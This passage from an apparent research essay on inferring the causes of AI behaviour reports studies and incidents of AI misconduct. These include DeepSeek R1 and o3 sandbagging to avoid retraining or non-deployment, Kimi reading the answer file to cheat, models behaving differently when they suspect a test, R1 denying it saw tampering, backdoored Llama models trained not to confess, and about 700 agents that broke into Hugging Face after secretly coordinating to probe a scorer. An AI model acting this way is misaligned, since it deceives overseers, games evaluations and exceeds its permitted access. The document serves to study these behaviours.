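In such a network, an investigator can rule out some of the circuits as explanations by running them on inputs outside the original test. Circuits that agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1 may give different outputs for 0.4 and 0.7, and any circuit whose output differs from the full network's on those inputs does not fully explain the network.

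## Why one clear result may still not decide

If a circuit's output differs from the full network's, the circuit is an incomplete explanation, because nothing else could account for the difference. Tests on a deployed language model, however, rely on auxiliary assumptions, and an unexpected result may mean that one of these was false.

### Duhem's case against crucial experiments

Pierre Duhem set out his objection to crucial experiments in a 1906 book on physical theory. His main example was an 1850 experiment on light. In Newton's theory, light consists of particles, and a beam bends as it enters water because the water attracts them. This attraction should also make light travel faster in water than in air. If light is a wave, it should travel more slowly. The French physicists Léon Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau found that light travels more slowly in water, and many people took this as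 proof that it is a wave.

Duhem thought the experiment showed much less. The result contradicts the particle theory as a whole, which includes the claim about attraction and many others, but doesn't show which claim is wrong. He thought physicists who cared enough could have kept the particles and changed something else. Disproving the particle theory wouldn't prove that light is a wave, either. Proof by contradiction works in mathematics because either a theorem or its opposite must be true, but light could be something other than particles or waves. Duhem pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had since explained it as an electrical disturbance.

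Weber (2009) replies in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* that Duhem assumed scientists may reason only by deduction. If they may also reason inductively, a well-controlled experiment can give them sufficient reason to prefer one hypothesis without proving it. Weber accepts that inductive reasoning has its own problems, which resemble those Duhem raised.

Another reply is that a crucial experiment can succeed without being decisive, although people often treat the two words as synonyms. *Crucial Experiments Vindicated* (2015) makes this distinction. It argues that we can describe what Foucault and Fizeau found without taking sides between the theories, so the finding is fairly stable even if later theories interpret it differently. Duhem's point about hidden assumptions applies to every experiment, so it is no special reason to avoid those designed to choose between rival explanations.

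In *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry*, Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that two experiments from the late eighteenth century did decide between selected testable hypotheses, and that each established the approximate truth of the winning hypothesis in the terms of the debate at the time. Such decisions can be slow. Wilhelm Johannsen's experiments on selecting beans for size and weight were central to a dispute over whether heredity changes gradually or in jumps, but geneticists took years to accept his claim that pure lines are stable, while they repeated similar experiments and argued about possible objections.

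### How much a single result can add

In Weber's view, the useful question is how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. The likelihood ratio measures this and can account for the risk that an auxiliary assumption is false.

Suppose an edit should make a behaviour disappear if explanation A is true and leave it unchanged if explanation B is true. The test's assumptions fail with probability *e*, and in the worst case a failure makes the behaviour disappear whichever explanation is true. The behaviour therefore always disappears if A is true, but disappears only with probability *e* if B is true. Seeing it disappear gives a likelihood ratio of 1/*e* in favour of A, however many responses the investigator draws.

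If *e* is 0.05, the ratio is 20. Someone who thought A and B equally likely before the test should now give A a probability of 95 per cent. Someone who gave A only 10 per cent started with odds of 1 to 9, so they should now give A odds of 20 to 9, or 69 per cent. The limit is higher if only some failures imitate A's result. If half do, the ratio is about 39.

The likelihood ratio of 3 × 10²³ for renaming Gemma's parameters accounted only for sampling noise. A response that stated no range also passed the check, so the test assumed that Gemma kept stating one after the renaming. If there was even a 1 per cent chance that the new names made Gemma stop stating ranges, the ratio is at most 100. Someone who had thought bad arithmetic was a million times more likely than misleading names to be the cause should still think it at least 10,000 times more likely, and should suspect the test. They could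 settle most of that doubt in a few minutes by reading the 30 responses.

A second test helps most if its assumptions can fail independently of the first test's. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing in this way, the chance that both mislead is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, which raises the limit to 400. The person who started at 10 per cent would then reach 98 per cent. If both tests rely on the same assumption, one failure spoils both and the limit stays at 20. If a shared assumption accounts for four of the five percentage points, the limit is only about 25. More renamings marked with the same yes/no question would share the assumption about ranges, but asking Gemma directly which values `randomNum(10, 2)` can return would not rely on it.

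By the same reasoning, how much a failed prediction should count against an explanation depends on how secure the assumptions are. Suppose an investigator gives an explanation a probability of 60 per cent, and the prediction will fail if either the explanation or an assumption is false. A failed prediction should lower the explanation's probability to 7 per cent if the assumptions had a 95 per cent chance of holding, but only to 43 per cent if they had a 50 per cent chance. So the advice of Singh, Kroiz and colleagues to discount failed predictions makes sense only when the assumptions are doubtful.

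### When it is unclear what an edit did

Singh and Kroiz encountered Duhem's problem when they studied a maths test that DeepSeek R1 and o3 often failed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. According to a file the models read, any model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would be trained to forget arithmetic. Singh and Kroiz suspected that R1 had misread this as an instruction to do badly, but first confirmed that it could do the maths. When they reversed the rule, so that a low score had the bad consequences, R1 scored below 50 per cent in only 5 of 432 runs.

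One of their edits told R1 that the goal was an accurate picture of its "maximum mathematical capabilities". If confusion had caused the sandbagging, this should have stopped it, but R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (35 per cent). In many of these, R1 acknowledged the new sentence and then decided to get some answers wrong so that it would be deployed. Singh and Kroiz concluded that the edit had failed to change how R1 understood the task, because R1 gave more weight to the file. But a model that simply wanted to be deployed would have done the same thing. Either the edit didn't remove the confusion or confusion wasn't the whole cause, and this result can't distinguish between the two.

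Other evidence supports confusion as the explanation for R1's behaviour. R1's output had shown confusion before any edits, and fuller edits almost eliminated the sandbagging. Singh and Kroiz could not read o3's full reasoning, but the same edits worked on o3, and they wrote that confusion explained its behaviour too.

A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, objected. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it would lead to an updated spreadsheet, lost points or a change in EU regulation. If o3 had been misreading the file as a request for a low score, it should have misread the other versions too. Singh and Kroiz's side replied that the prompt had opened with a statement that the researchers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed.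 Only a threat to deployment conflicts with that statement, they argued, so confusion predicts the same pattern. They also conceded that the confusion explanation was "far from conclusive" for o3, and expressed regret for the wording of the original conclusion.

Removing the opening sentence and then varying the consequences would separate the explanations. The critic's team had already run this test, with 200 samples for each version. Under a minimal prompt, the original threat lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points (*p* < 0.001). None of the four harmless consequences lowered it significantly under any of seven prompts. Singh and Kroiz's side accepted that this answered their objection.

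This is good evidence that o3's sandbagging was partly a response to the consequences themselves, which is all the critic claimed. The size of that part is harder to determine, because Singh and Kroiz's edits reduced o3's sandbagging to zero. The critic gave that result little weight because some combination of edits will almost always remove a bad behaviour. But Singh and Kroiz had designed their edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they hadn't searched for edits that worked on o3. The edits may still have worked by weakening the threat, however.

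### Whether the model believes the scene

Researchers study most worrying behaviour in invented situations, and assume that the model treats them as real. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on that assumption, using the example of a coding assistant with a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. A company will release the assistant if it writes secure code in all of 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code 1 per cent of the time, both in tests and in use, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that the assistant is aligned.

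But a misaligned assistant that can recognise a test will pass all 1,000 and misbehave later. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a misaligned assistant can do this, the likelihood ratio from a clean record is about 20 instead of 23,000. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not raise it above 20.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The paper also reports that all six open-weight models studied represented evaluation and deployment differently at some layers. Like any reading of activations, this result alone doesn't show that the difference affects what the models do.

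Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* found that investigators can't correct for Gemini's awareness of being tested by assuming that it always makes the model look better than it is. The researchers used 40 workplace tasks in which the goal conflicted with ethics, a puzzle about guessing a secret number, and a version of the blackmail scenario. A language model read Gemini's reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly thought the situation was contrived. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in those runs as it did overall.

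The average combined two opposite effects. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scene for a puzzle or a harmless simulation. In one run it described the blackmail scenario as a "classic puzzle setup" whose solution was to blackmail the character. The rate of misbehaviour in such tests could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use. Claude seems to differ. Google DeepMind cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude misbehaves less when it mentions being tested, and more when researchers alter its activations to suppress such remarks.

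Google DeepMind says it has no direct evidence that the puzzle interpretation caused the bad behaviour. A model already inclined to blackmail might use the puzzle as an excuse. The researchers find this unlikely, because these tests judge a model by its actions, so an excuse in its private reasoning would not improve its score.

A model's awareness of being tested also makes prompt edits harder to interpret. In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a number using clues that were often wrong, and it usually cheated by reading the file that contained the answer. To test whether the pressure of being assessed contributed, Singh and Kroiz presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. But Kimi's reasoning showed that the casual version also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably increased cheating. The 20-point fall may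 therefore understate the effect of being assessed.

Making a scene more realistic doesn't always help. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes Gemini 3 treating a non-fiction newsletter as fiction, partly because the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, which Gemini believed was in the future, and partly because it did not believe GPT-5 was a real model. An investigator who replays a real incident might have the same difficulty if the incident happened after the model's training data ends.

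One way to check whether a model already believes it is being tested is to tell it that it is. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this with some of its models by beginning every prompt with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. If the models had already assumed this, the sentence should not have changed the bias, but it did. The researchers concluded that hidden awareness of being tested was unlikely to explain the original bias. The result is stronger evidence against the models having been sure they were in a test than against their having suspected it, because a suspicious model might also react to having its suspicion confirmed.

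### Whether the test could have come out the other way

An investigator also has to assume that the model could have behaved as a rival explanation predicts. In the experiment on R1's deceptive answers, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a maths test too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. Someone then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious about the test materials. Singh and Kroiz counted "no" as deception, but R1 might have thought that the note wasn't part of the materials. They therefore ran a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, giving R1 little reason to hide it. R1 answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood that the question covered the note.

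Rare behaviours cause a different problem. To test whether a threat makes a model misbehave, researchers need a scene where the model misbehaves at least sometimes. Otherwise, removing the threat can't reduce the misbehaviour. The first versions of the scenes in *Propensity Inference* typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which the way researchers chose the scene produces the effect they then measure.

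Chance alone can produce a clear but misleading result, just as it can make one of many useless edits look like a cause. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a scene containing a threat, all with a true misbehaviour rate of 10 per cent, and keeps the version that scores highest over 30 runs each. That version will probably score 20 per cent or more. If the team then removes the threat and gets 10 per cent, the threat will seem to have at least doubled the rate, although the true rate with the threat was also 10 per cent.

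Fresh runs of the chosen version would expose that mistake, but they wouldn't help if the team had found a scene that produces the misbehaviour only in its exact form. Almost any change to such a scene might reduce the misbehaviour, including removing a threat that doesn't matter in itself. *Propensity Inference* therefore tests its modifications on random combinations of the features under study, and on randomly chosen models, instead of on the one combination thought most likely to produce misbehaviour. A team working with a single scene could use a matched control, removing an equally prominent detail that has nothing to do with the threat.

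### Causes that hide each other

Even with sound assumptions, single edits can miss causes that stand in for one another, as the reasons behind Kimi K2.5's warning to investors did. They can also lead two investigators to opposite conclusions. Imagine a model that often deletes a monitoring script. Its instructions say that the program must run as fast as possible, and a note in the code says that the script is obsolete. The investigator runs all four combinations, with these made-up results:

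| | Note present | Note removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed instruction present** | 80% | 79% |
| **Speed instruction removed** | 78% | 5% |

An investigator who removed only the note would see the rate fall by one point, rule out the note and conclude that the speed instruction was responsible. A colleague who removed only the speed instruction would see a fall of two points and conclude the opposite. Both results are clear, and larger samples would only make the investigators more confident. Only the fourth combination, with both features removed, shows that together they account for 75 points. Backup heads can likewise hide the importance of an ablated attention head.

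If the behaviour needed both features, removing either one would reduce the rate to about 5 per cent, so each investigator would think they had found the cause. As in the previous case, the mistake would be to treat the two explanations as rivals when both were true.

The number of responses needed to test every combination grows quickly. Six features have 64 combinations, which would take 1,920 responses at 30 each. *Propensity Inference* varied 12 features, choosing their values at random for each run, and estimated the effect of each with a statistical model. The model adds up the effects on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This works if the features act independently on that scale. In the monitoring example, adding the two small effects would predict a rate of 77 per cent with both features removed, but the actual rate is 5 per cent.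 An investigator who suspects that one feature can substitute for another has to include a term for the pair or run the fourth combination.

### Several faults behind one complaint

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the model. From 5 August, 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Later in August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the same week, new code for choosing each next word triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and the most probable word was sometimes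 left out of the choices.

Each of these faults caused problems on its own, so they weren't a joint cause like the one in the table. But anyone looking for a single explanation would have failed. If Anthropic had reversed just one of the changes, complaints would have continued because of the other faults, and that change might have seemed harmless. Anthropic says each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which looked like random deterioration.

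A workaround also hid the compiler bug for a time. Anthropic had added it in December 2024 for a related problem. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper bug. The bug's effects then changed with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on, so examining the bug could alter it. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

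Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026 that is closer to a joint cause. Anthropic had added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but the line reduced code quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic reversed the change.

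Users also complained that the model was forgetful, which had another cause. Anthropic had meant the tool to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing this, partly because a separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause, and until then a normal session on their own machines was weak evidence that the users were mistaken.

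## Scoring investigators where the true cause is known

The true causes of a language model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can say how often a method of investigation produces wrong explanations. CHIVE made it possible to partly check explanations, because its experiments measured which edits change a behaviour, but those measurements do not establish why the edits change it.

Researchers plant a cause in a system by building or training it in, hide it from the investigator, and score the investigator's answer. In recent work the investigator is usually an AI agent, because human investigators are scarce and cannot be retested on the same system once they know the answer.

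### A hidden fault among twenty genes

The simulated gene networks described earlier have the most complete answer key, because their builders could calculate the result of every permitted experiment. Gogleva and colleagues had seven language models investigate these networks. The results are about how language models reason from experiments. Whether the same models would make the same mistakes when investigating another language model is untested.

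Each network had 20 genes that raised or lowered one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. The hidden fault was a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that was permanently on, and it pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range. An agent could raise, reduce or block a gene's activity, switch on signals and observe the effect on the traits. It had 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with some left over. It had to name the faulty component and the type of fault before it could try to repair the traits, so that it couldn't guess the fault by trying repairs until one worked. All the names were invented, so knowledge of real biology didn't help.

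Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but diagnosed only 55 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 and diagnosed 35 per cent. All seven models scored higher on repair than on diagnosis, although GPT-4o's repair score of 10 per cent was no better than the 15 per cent for doing nothing. (In three networks the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that random noise could carry it back.)

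An agent can repair a gene network without understanding it because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. If a stuck gene raises a trait through a second gene, blocking the second gene returns the trait to normal without fixing the stuck one. Someone who rewords a prompt until a model stops misbehaving, then concludes that the last wording they changed was the cause, similarly risks mistaking a workaround for an explanation.

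### Why the agents got it wrong

Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the cause of the wrong diagnoses by process of elimination. One possibility was that the models ran too few experiments. Models averaged between 7.4 and 24.1 experiments per session, and those that ran more tended to diagnose better. But when the researchers compared sessions from the same model, the longer ones were right 26 per cent of the time and the shorter ones 29 per cent.

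Missing evidence did not explain the failures either. In 53 of the 60 networks, the permitted experiments could distinguish the true fault from every rival. The models did no better on networks where only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms (31 per cent) than on those where rivals also fitted but an experiment could exclude them (30 per cent). However, the count of 53 is for an investigator who already knows how the genes are connected. The agents had to work that out from the same 31 experiments, which made their task harder.

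In 91 per cent of sessions, the agents ran at least one experiment that discriminated between the true fault and a rival before committing to a diagnosis. They gave the right diagnosis in only 30 per cent of those sessions, although they typically ran another 16 experiments after the first discriminating result. Of the experiments they chose, 24.1 per cent were discriminating, compared with 19.2 per cent of experiments picked at random. This is a slight preference, far weaker than if they had chosen tests by expected information gain. The weak preference hardly affected whether they found discriminating evidence, because even at the random rate, ten experiments would include a discriminating one about 88 per cent of the time.

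One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tried raising, reducing and blocking it. Each time, the result was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted, but never by the margin that Gogleva and colleagues require of a discriminating result. After 14 more experiments, the agent named G008 anyway. It then ran a discriminating experiment, in which a trait measured 0.60 where a fault in G008 predicted 0.79, but it could no longer change its diagnosis. Its repair worked even though the diagnosis was wrong.

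Faults in signals were even harder. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the simulated environment, explains that a signal stuck on can look exactly like a gene stuck on. Switching on the suspected signal can tell them apart, because nothing should change if it is already on. On the eight networks with this kind of fault, agents ran that test before committing to an answer in 36 of 56 sessions. Only one session earned any credit, half a mark for naming the right signal but the wrong type of fault. Perhaps the agents took the lack of change to mean that the signal was irrelevant. According to a note on the paper, later corrections to the environment affect some of its results.

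When agents pushed the faulty component both up and down before giving a diagnosis, they were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when they pushed it in only one direction. Agents were never right in the 108 sessions where they didn't touch the faulty component. All seven models showed the same pattern.

Testing a gene by both raising and lowering it may make the results easier to interpret. If raising a gene does nothing, the gene may already be stuck at its highest level or may have little influence on the traits, and lowering it can help to show which. But an agent that already suspects the right gene will probably test it more thoroughly, so the suspicion would explain both the testing and the success. To find out whether the testing itself helps, researchers could require randomly chosen agents to test each suspect in both directions. Testing in both directions is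 not enough to identify the right gene, since the agent that blamed G008 had done so.

### Replaying the same evidence with less help

To find out where the reasoning broke down, Gogleva and colleagues cut off 43 real sessions, nearly all by Opus 4.6, just before the diagnosis. All seven models then answered questions about these shortened sessions, with less help at each stage. The figures are the lowest and highest scores among the models.

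| What the model had to work with | Correct |
|---|---|
| One discriminating result, two candidate faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The whole record, both faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The whole record and both faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| The whole record only | 37–77% |
| Its own investigation of the same networks | 9–58% |

The large drop in scores came when the predictions were removed. With the predictions, a model could find the decisive result among a median of 22 experiments and draw the right conclusion, but without them it had to work out what each fault would have done to the traits. Some models then did little better than chance at choosing between the two candidates. Every model got worse, and the same thing happened with records from a different model's sessions. For the `randomNum` error, the table of predictions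 had already set out what each explanation implied.

The result has two weaknesses. The models had to answer in at most 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), which is little room to simulate a network of 20 genes whose connections they must infer, so the study may understate what models can do with more space. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 also scored 53 per cent when choosing between two faults but 77 per cent when naming the fault unaided. A model that can name the fault should be able to pick it out of two, so something other than the missing predictions affected Qwen's answers.

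The models were also poor at recognising uninformative results. Gogleva and colleagues showed them 43 results for which the two faults predicted almost the same reading, and reminded them of the size of the noise. The models identified these results as inconclusive only 30 to 53 per cent of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer, which meant treating a likelihood ratio of about 1 as support.

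### Language models with planted behaviours

Other researchers plant the cause in a language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them copy evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

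The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and change its system prompt. In some runs it also had an extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with no chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
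| Same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Agent writes the start of the model's reply, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools therefore needed no access to the model's internals, and worked by getting the model to produce text resembling its training data. When one tool had a model that favoured Anthropic's researchers write the user's next message, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, but it rarely found it with chat alone.

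Without a helper to write the prompts, the same techniques didn't help, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

Tools that read or alter activations had mixed results. On models trained with documents and the milder method against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models with the stronger training they lowered it slightly. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to government and regulation, which helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Two of the helper-assisted tools each raised this to 15. The poor result for honesty steering shows the risk of false confessions, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent then investigated them.

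Sometimes the agent had good evidence and misread it, much as the agents did in the gene networks. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. In another case, the planted behaviour was to write code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

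AuditBench only partly tests whether an agent can rule out rival explanations. An agent succeeds if the right behaviour is anywhere among its ten guesses, so it can score full marks without ruling out the other nine. Its task is also to discover what the model does, not to work out which of several causes produced a known behaviour. Llama has quirks that nobody planted, so an agent might get no credit for reporting a real problem.

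### Planted causes can be too easy or too hard

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than a natural one. Minder and colleagues measured these traces in 33 models, some trained on false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, the average difference translated into "cat" and "kitty", even though the model's training data consisted of lists of numbers.

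An agent that could see these differences and ask the models five questions identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent that could not see them did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. This advantage seems to come from overfitting. The training examples all shared a theme, so the models learned to represent that theme whatever they were reading. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Mixing the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text also removed most of the advantage, though in some models it weakened the planted belief too. A tool that finds a narrow planted behaviour may therefore be detecting how researchers planted it.

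In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the success of interpretability tools depends on the way a model was trained. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, the models showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model, and no ranking of the training methods held in every case. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, often produced models that were harder to interpret. Models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still.

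Careless planting can also make a cause harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a normal conversation, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, then gave an agent help in working out the rule from the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activations favour. The logit lens helped most with models that had recovered most of their general abilities. Among 19 models trained by Szablewski and colleagues, it also worked better on those that scored higher on general knowledge. These are correlations, and the training that preserved a model's abilities might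 have made the quirk easier to read for some other reason.

A success rate on planted causes can be too high or too low, and nobody knows which training recipe best reproduces a behaviour that arises naturally. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents with the milder method of discouraging confession to 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. No tool raised the agent's success on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing a tool on models made with many recipes.

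### How AI agents treat evidence in other sciences

Agents might reason better on more familiar puzzles than gene networks and hidden quirks. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks only required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules. Others required it to rule out possible answers. In one, the agent had a limited sample of a solution and had to identify the metal ions in it by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. In another, it had to infer a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

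The agents did well on the procedures, but on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task on identifying molecules, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the agents' written reasoning with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief, and record how the steps depended on one another. In 68 per cent of these records, the agent collected a result and did not use it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. The agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26 per cent, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

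The 68 per cent is the share of records in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was highest, at 82 per cent, on the procedural tasks, where agents did best, which suggests that ignoring a result is often harmless. The labels also cover only what the agents wrote down, and an agent may use a result without mentioning it. Sonnet 4.5 was both the labeller and one of the three models under study, although it agreed with human experts on about 96 per cent of labels in a sample of 25 records.

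The figures on refutation are more damaging, because an agent that reasons by elimination has to drop a hypothesis when a test goes against it. In a statistical model of the agents' success, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation, and the choice between two kinds of surrounding software accounted for 1.5 per cent. Giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt helped on procedural tasks, but on the harder tasks it helped only when they received almost the whole solution.

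### Prompting agents to choose tests that separate rivals

If agents seldom look for tests that could refute their theories, a natural remedy is to make them do so. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *UltraDiscovery*, using a simulated world of feeders, signalling units and shipments. The agent starts with the theory that each visible object is a separate individual working at its own rate, which works perfectly in the introduction. Then anomalies appear everywhere, and activity stalls at regular intervals. In fact, several visible objects can be a single hidden individual that operates as one object at a time. The agent has 200 actions to find this out, and Li and colleagues count how many of 18 findings it both gathers evidence for and states in its notes.

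The researchers gave five models software that made them list rival explanations and the outcomes each predicted. For every proposed test, the software also checked which explanations the test could refute. The agents experimented more with the software: they never changed anything in the world in 5 of 39 runs, compared with 18 of 39 without it. But the number of findings rose by only 0.26 out of 18, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.56, which is compatible with no improvement and excludes a large one. Asking the agents to review their own explanation from time to time raised the number by about as much (0.23), with about a twentieth as many extra calls to the model.

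One reason may be that the software relied on the model to predict what each rival account implied. In the gene-network work, the seven models failed at this step when Gogleva and colleagues stopped supplying the predictions. A screen based on wrong predictions can approve tests that don't distinguish the accounts.

In UltraDiscovery, too, the agents usually didn't think of the true explanation. Across the eleven models in the main comparison, agents that had to find the explanation for themselves gave up the original theory in 46 per cent of runs on average, but none proposed a hidden individual behind several objects. When Li and colleagues described the hidden law to the agents without giving the details, the agents tried to intervene about three times as often but made only about one more finding, so having the right idea was not enough.

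Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, running in their developers' own software, made 7.6 and 7.1 findings per run, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the software. Neither named the hidden individual without being told of it. At the end of each run, the agent had to predict three readings after a change it had not seen before. No system got all three right within 200 actions. With 600 actions, Fable 5.1 got all three right once, after receiving both the description of the law and records that had already brought the scattered evidence together.

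## Judging a written case that rests on elimination

A real incident has no planted cause to check an explanation against, so readers have to judge the investigators' report by its evidence and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a computer-security benchmark. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

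The difference affects the remedy, because keeping the answers somewhere safer might stop agents that are trying to steal them, but not agents that are trying to find out how they will be marked.

### The evidence about motive

Each agent had to obtain a secret string from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included many tasks where this was impossible, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these tasks. Within hours they had found a general way to work out the strings without using the flaw. But they wrongly believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

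The investigators had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive each one expressed. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 expressed both, so the tags do little to separate the two motives. The AI readers also judged which motive was primary, choosing the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent.

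METR had no time to check these labels carefully. If 15 of the 60 agents labelled as interested in the scorer wanted solutions instead, the two groups would be the same size. Some agents labelled as wanting solutions could also be mislabelled, because METR thinks some agents wanted records of earlier attempts for reasons other than finding a solution.

### Setting the rivals side by side

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, devised a method for weighing rival explanations called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought analysts tend to settle on the first plausible explanation and then collect support for it. In his method, they list all the explanations and all the evidence, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation, and prefer the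 explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. They then check whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence.

A table for the Hugging Face case might look like this. "Yes" means the evidence fits the explanation, and "no" means it counts against it.

| Evidence | Wanted to understand the scorer | Wanted solutions | Obeyed another agent's assignment | Copied the other agents |
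|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents could already work out the strings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many were sure their task had no genuine solution | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| They looked for records of earlier attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
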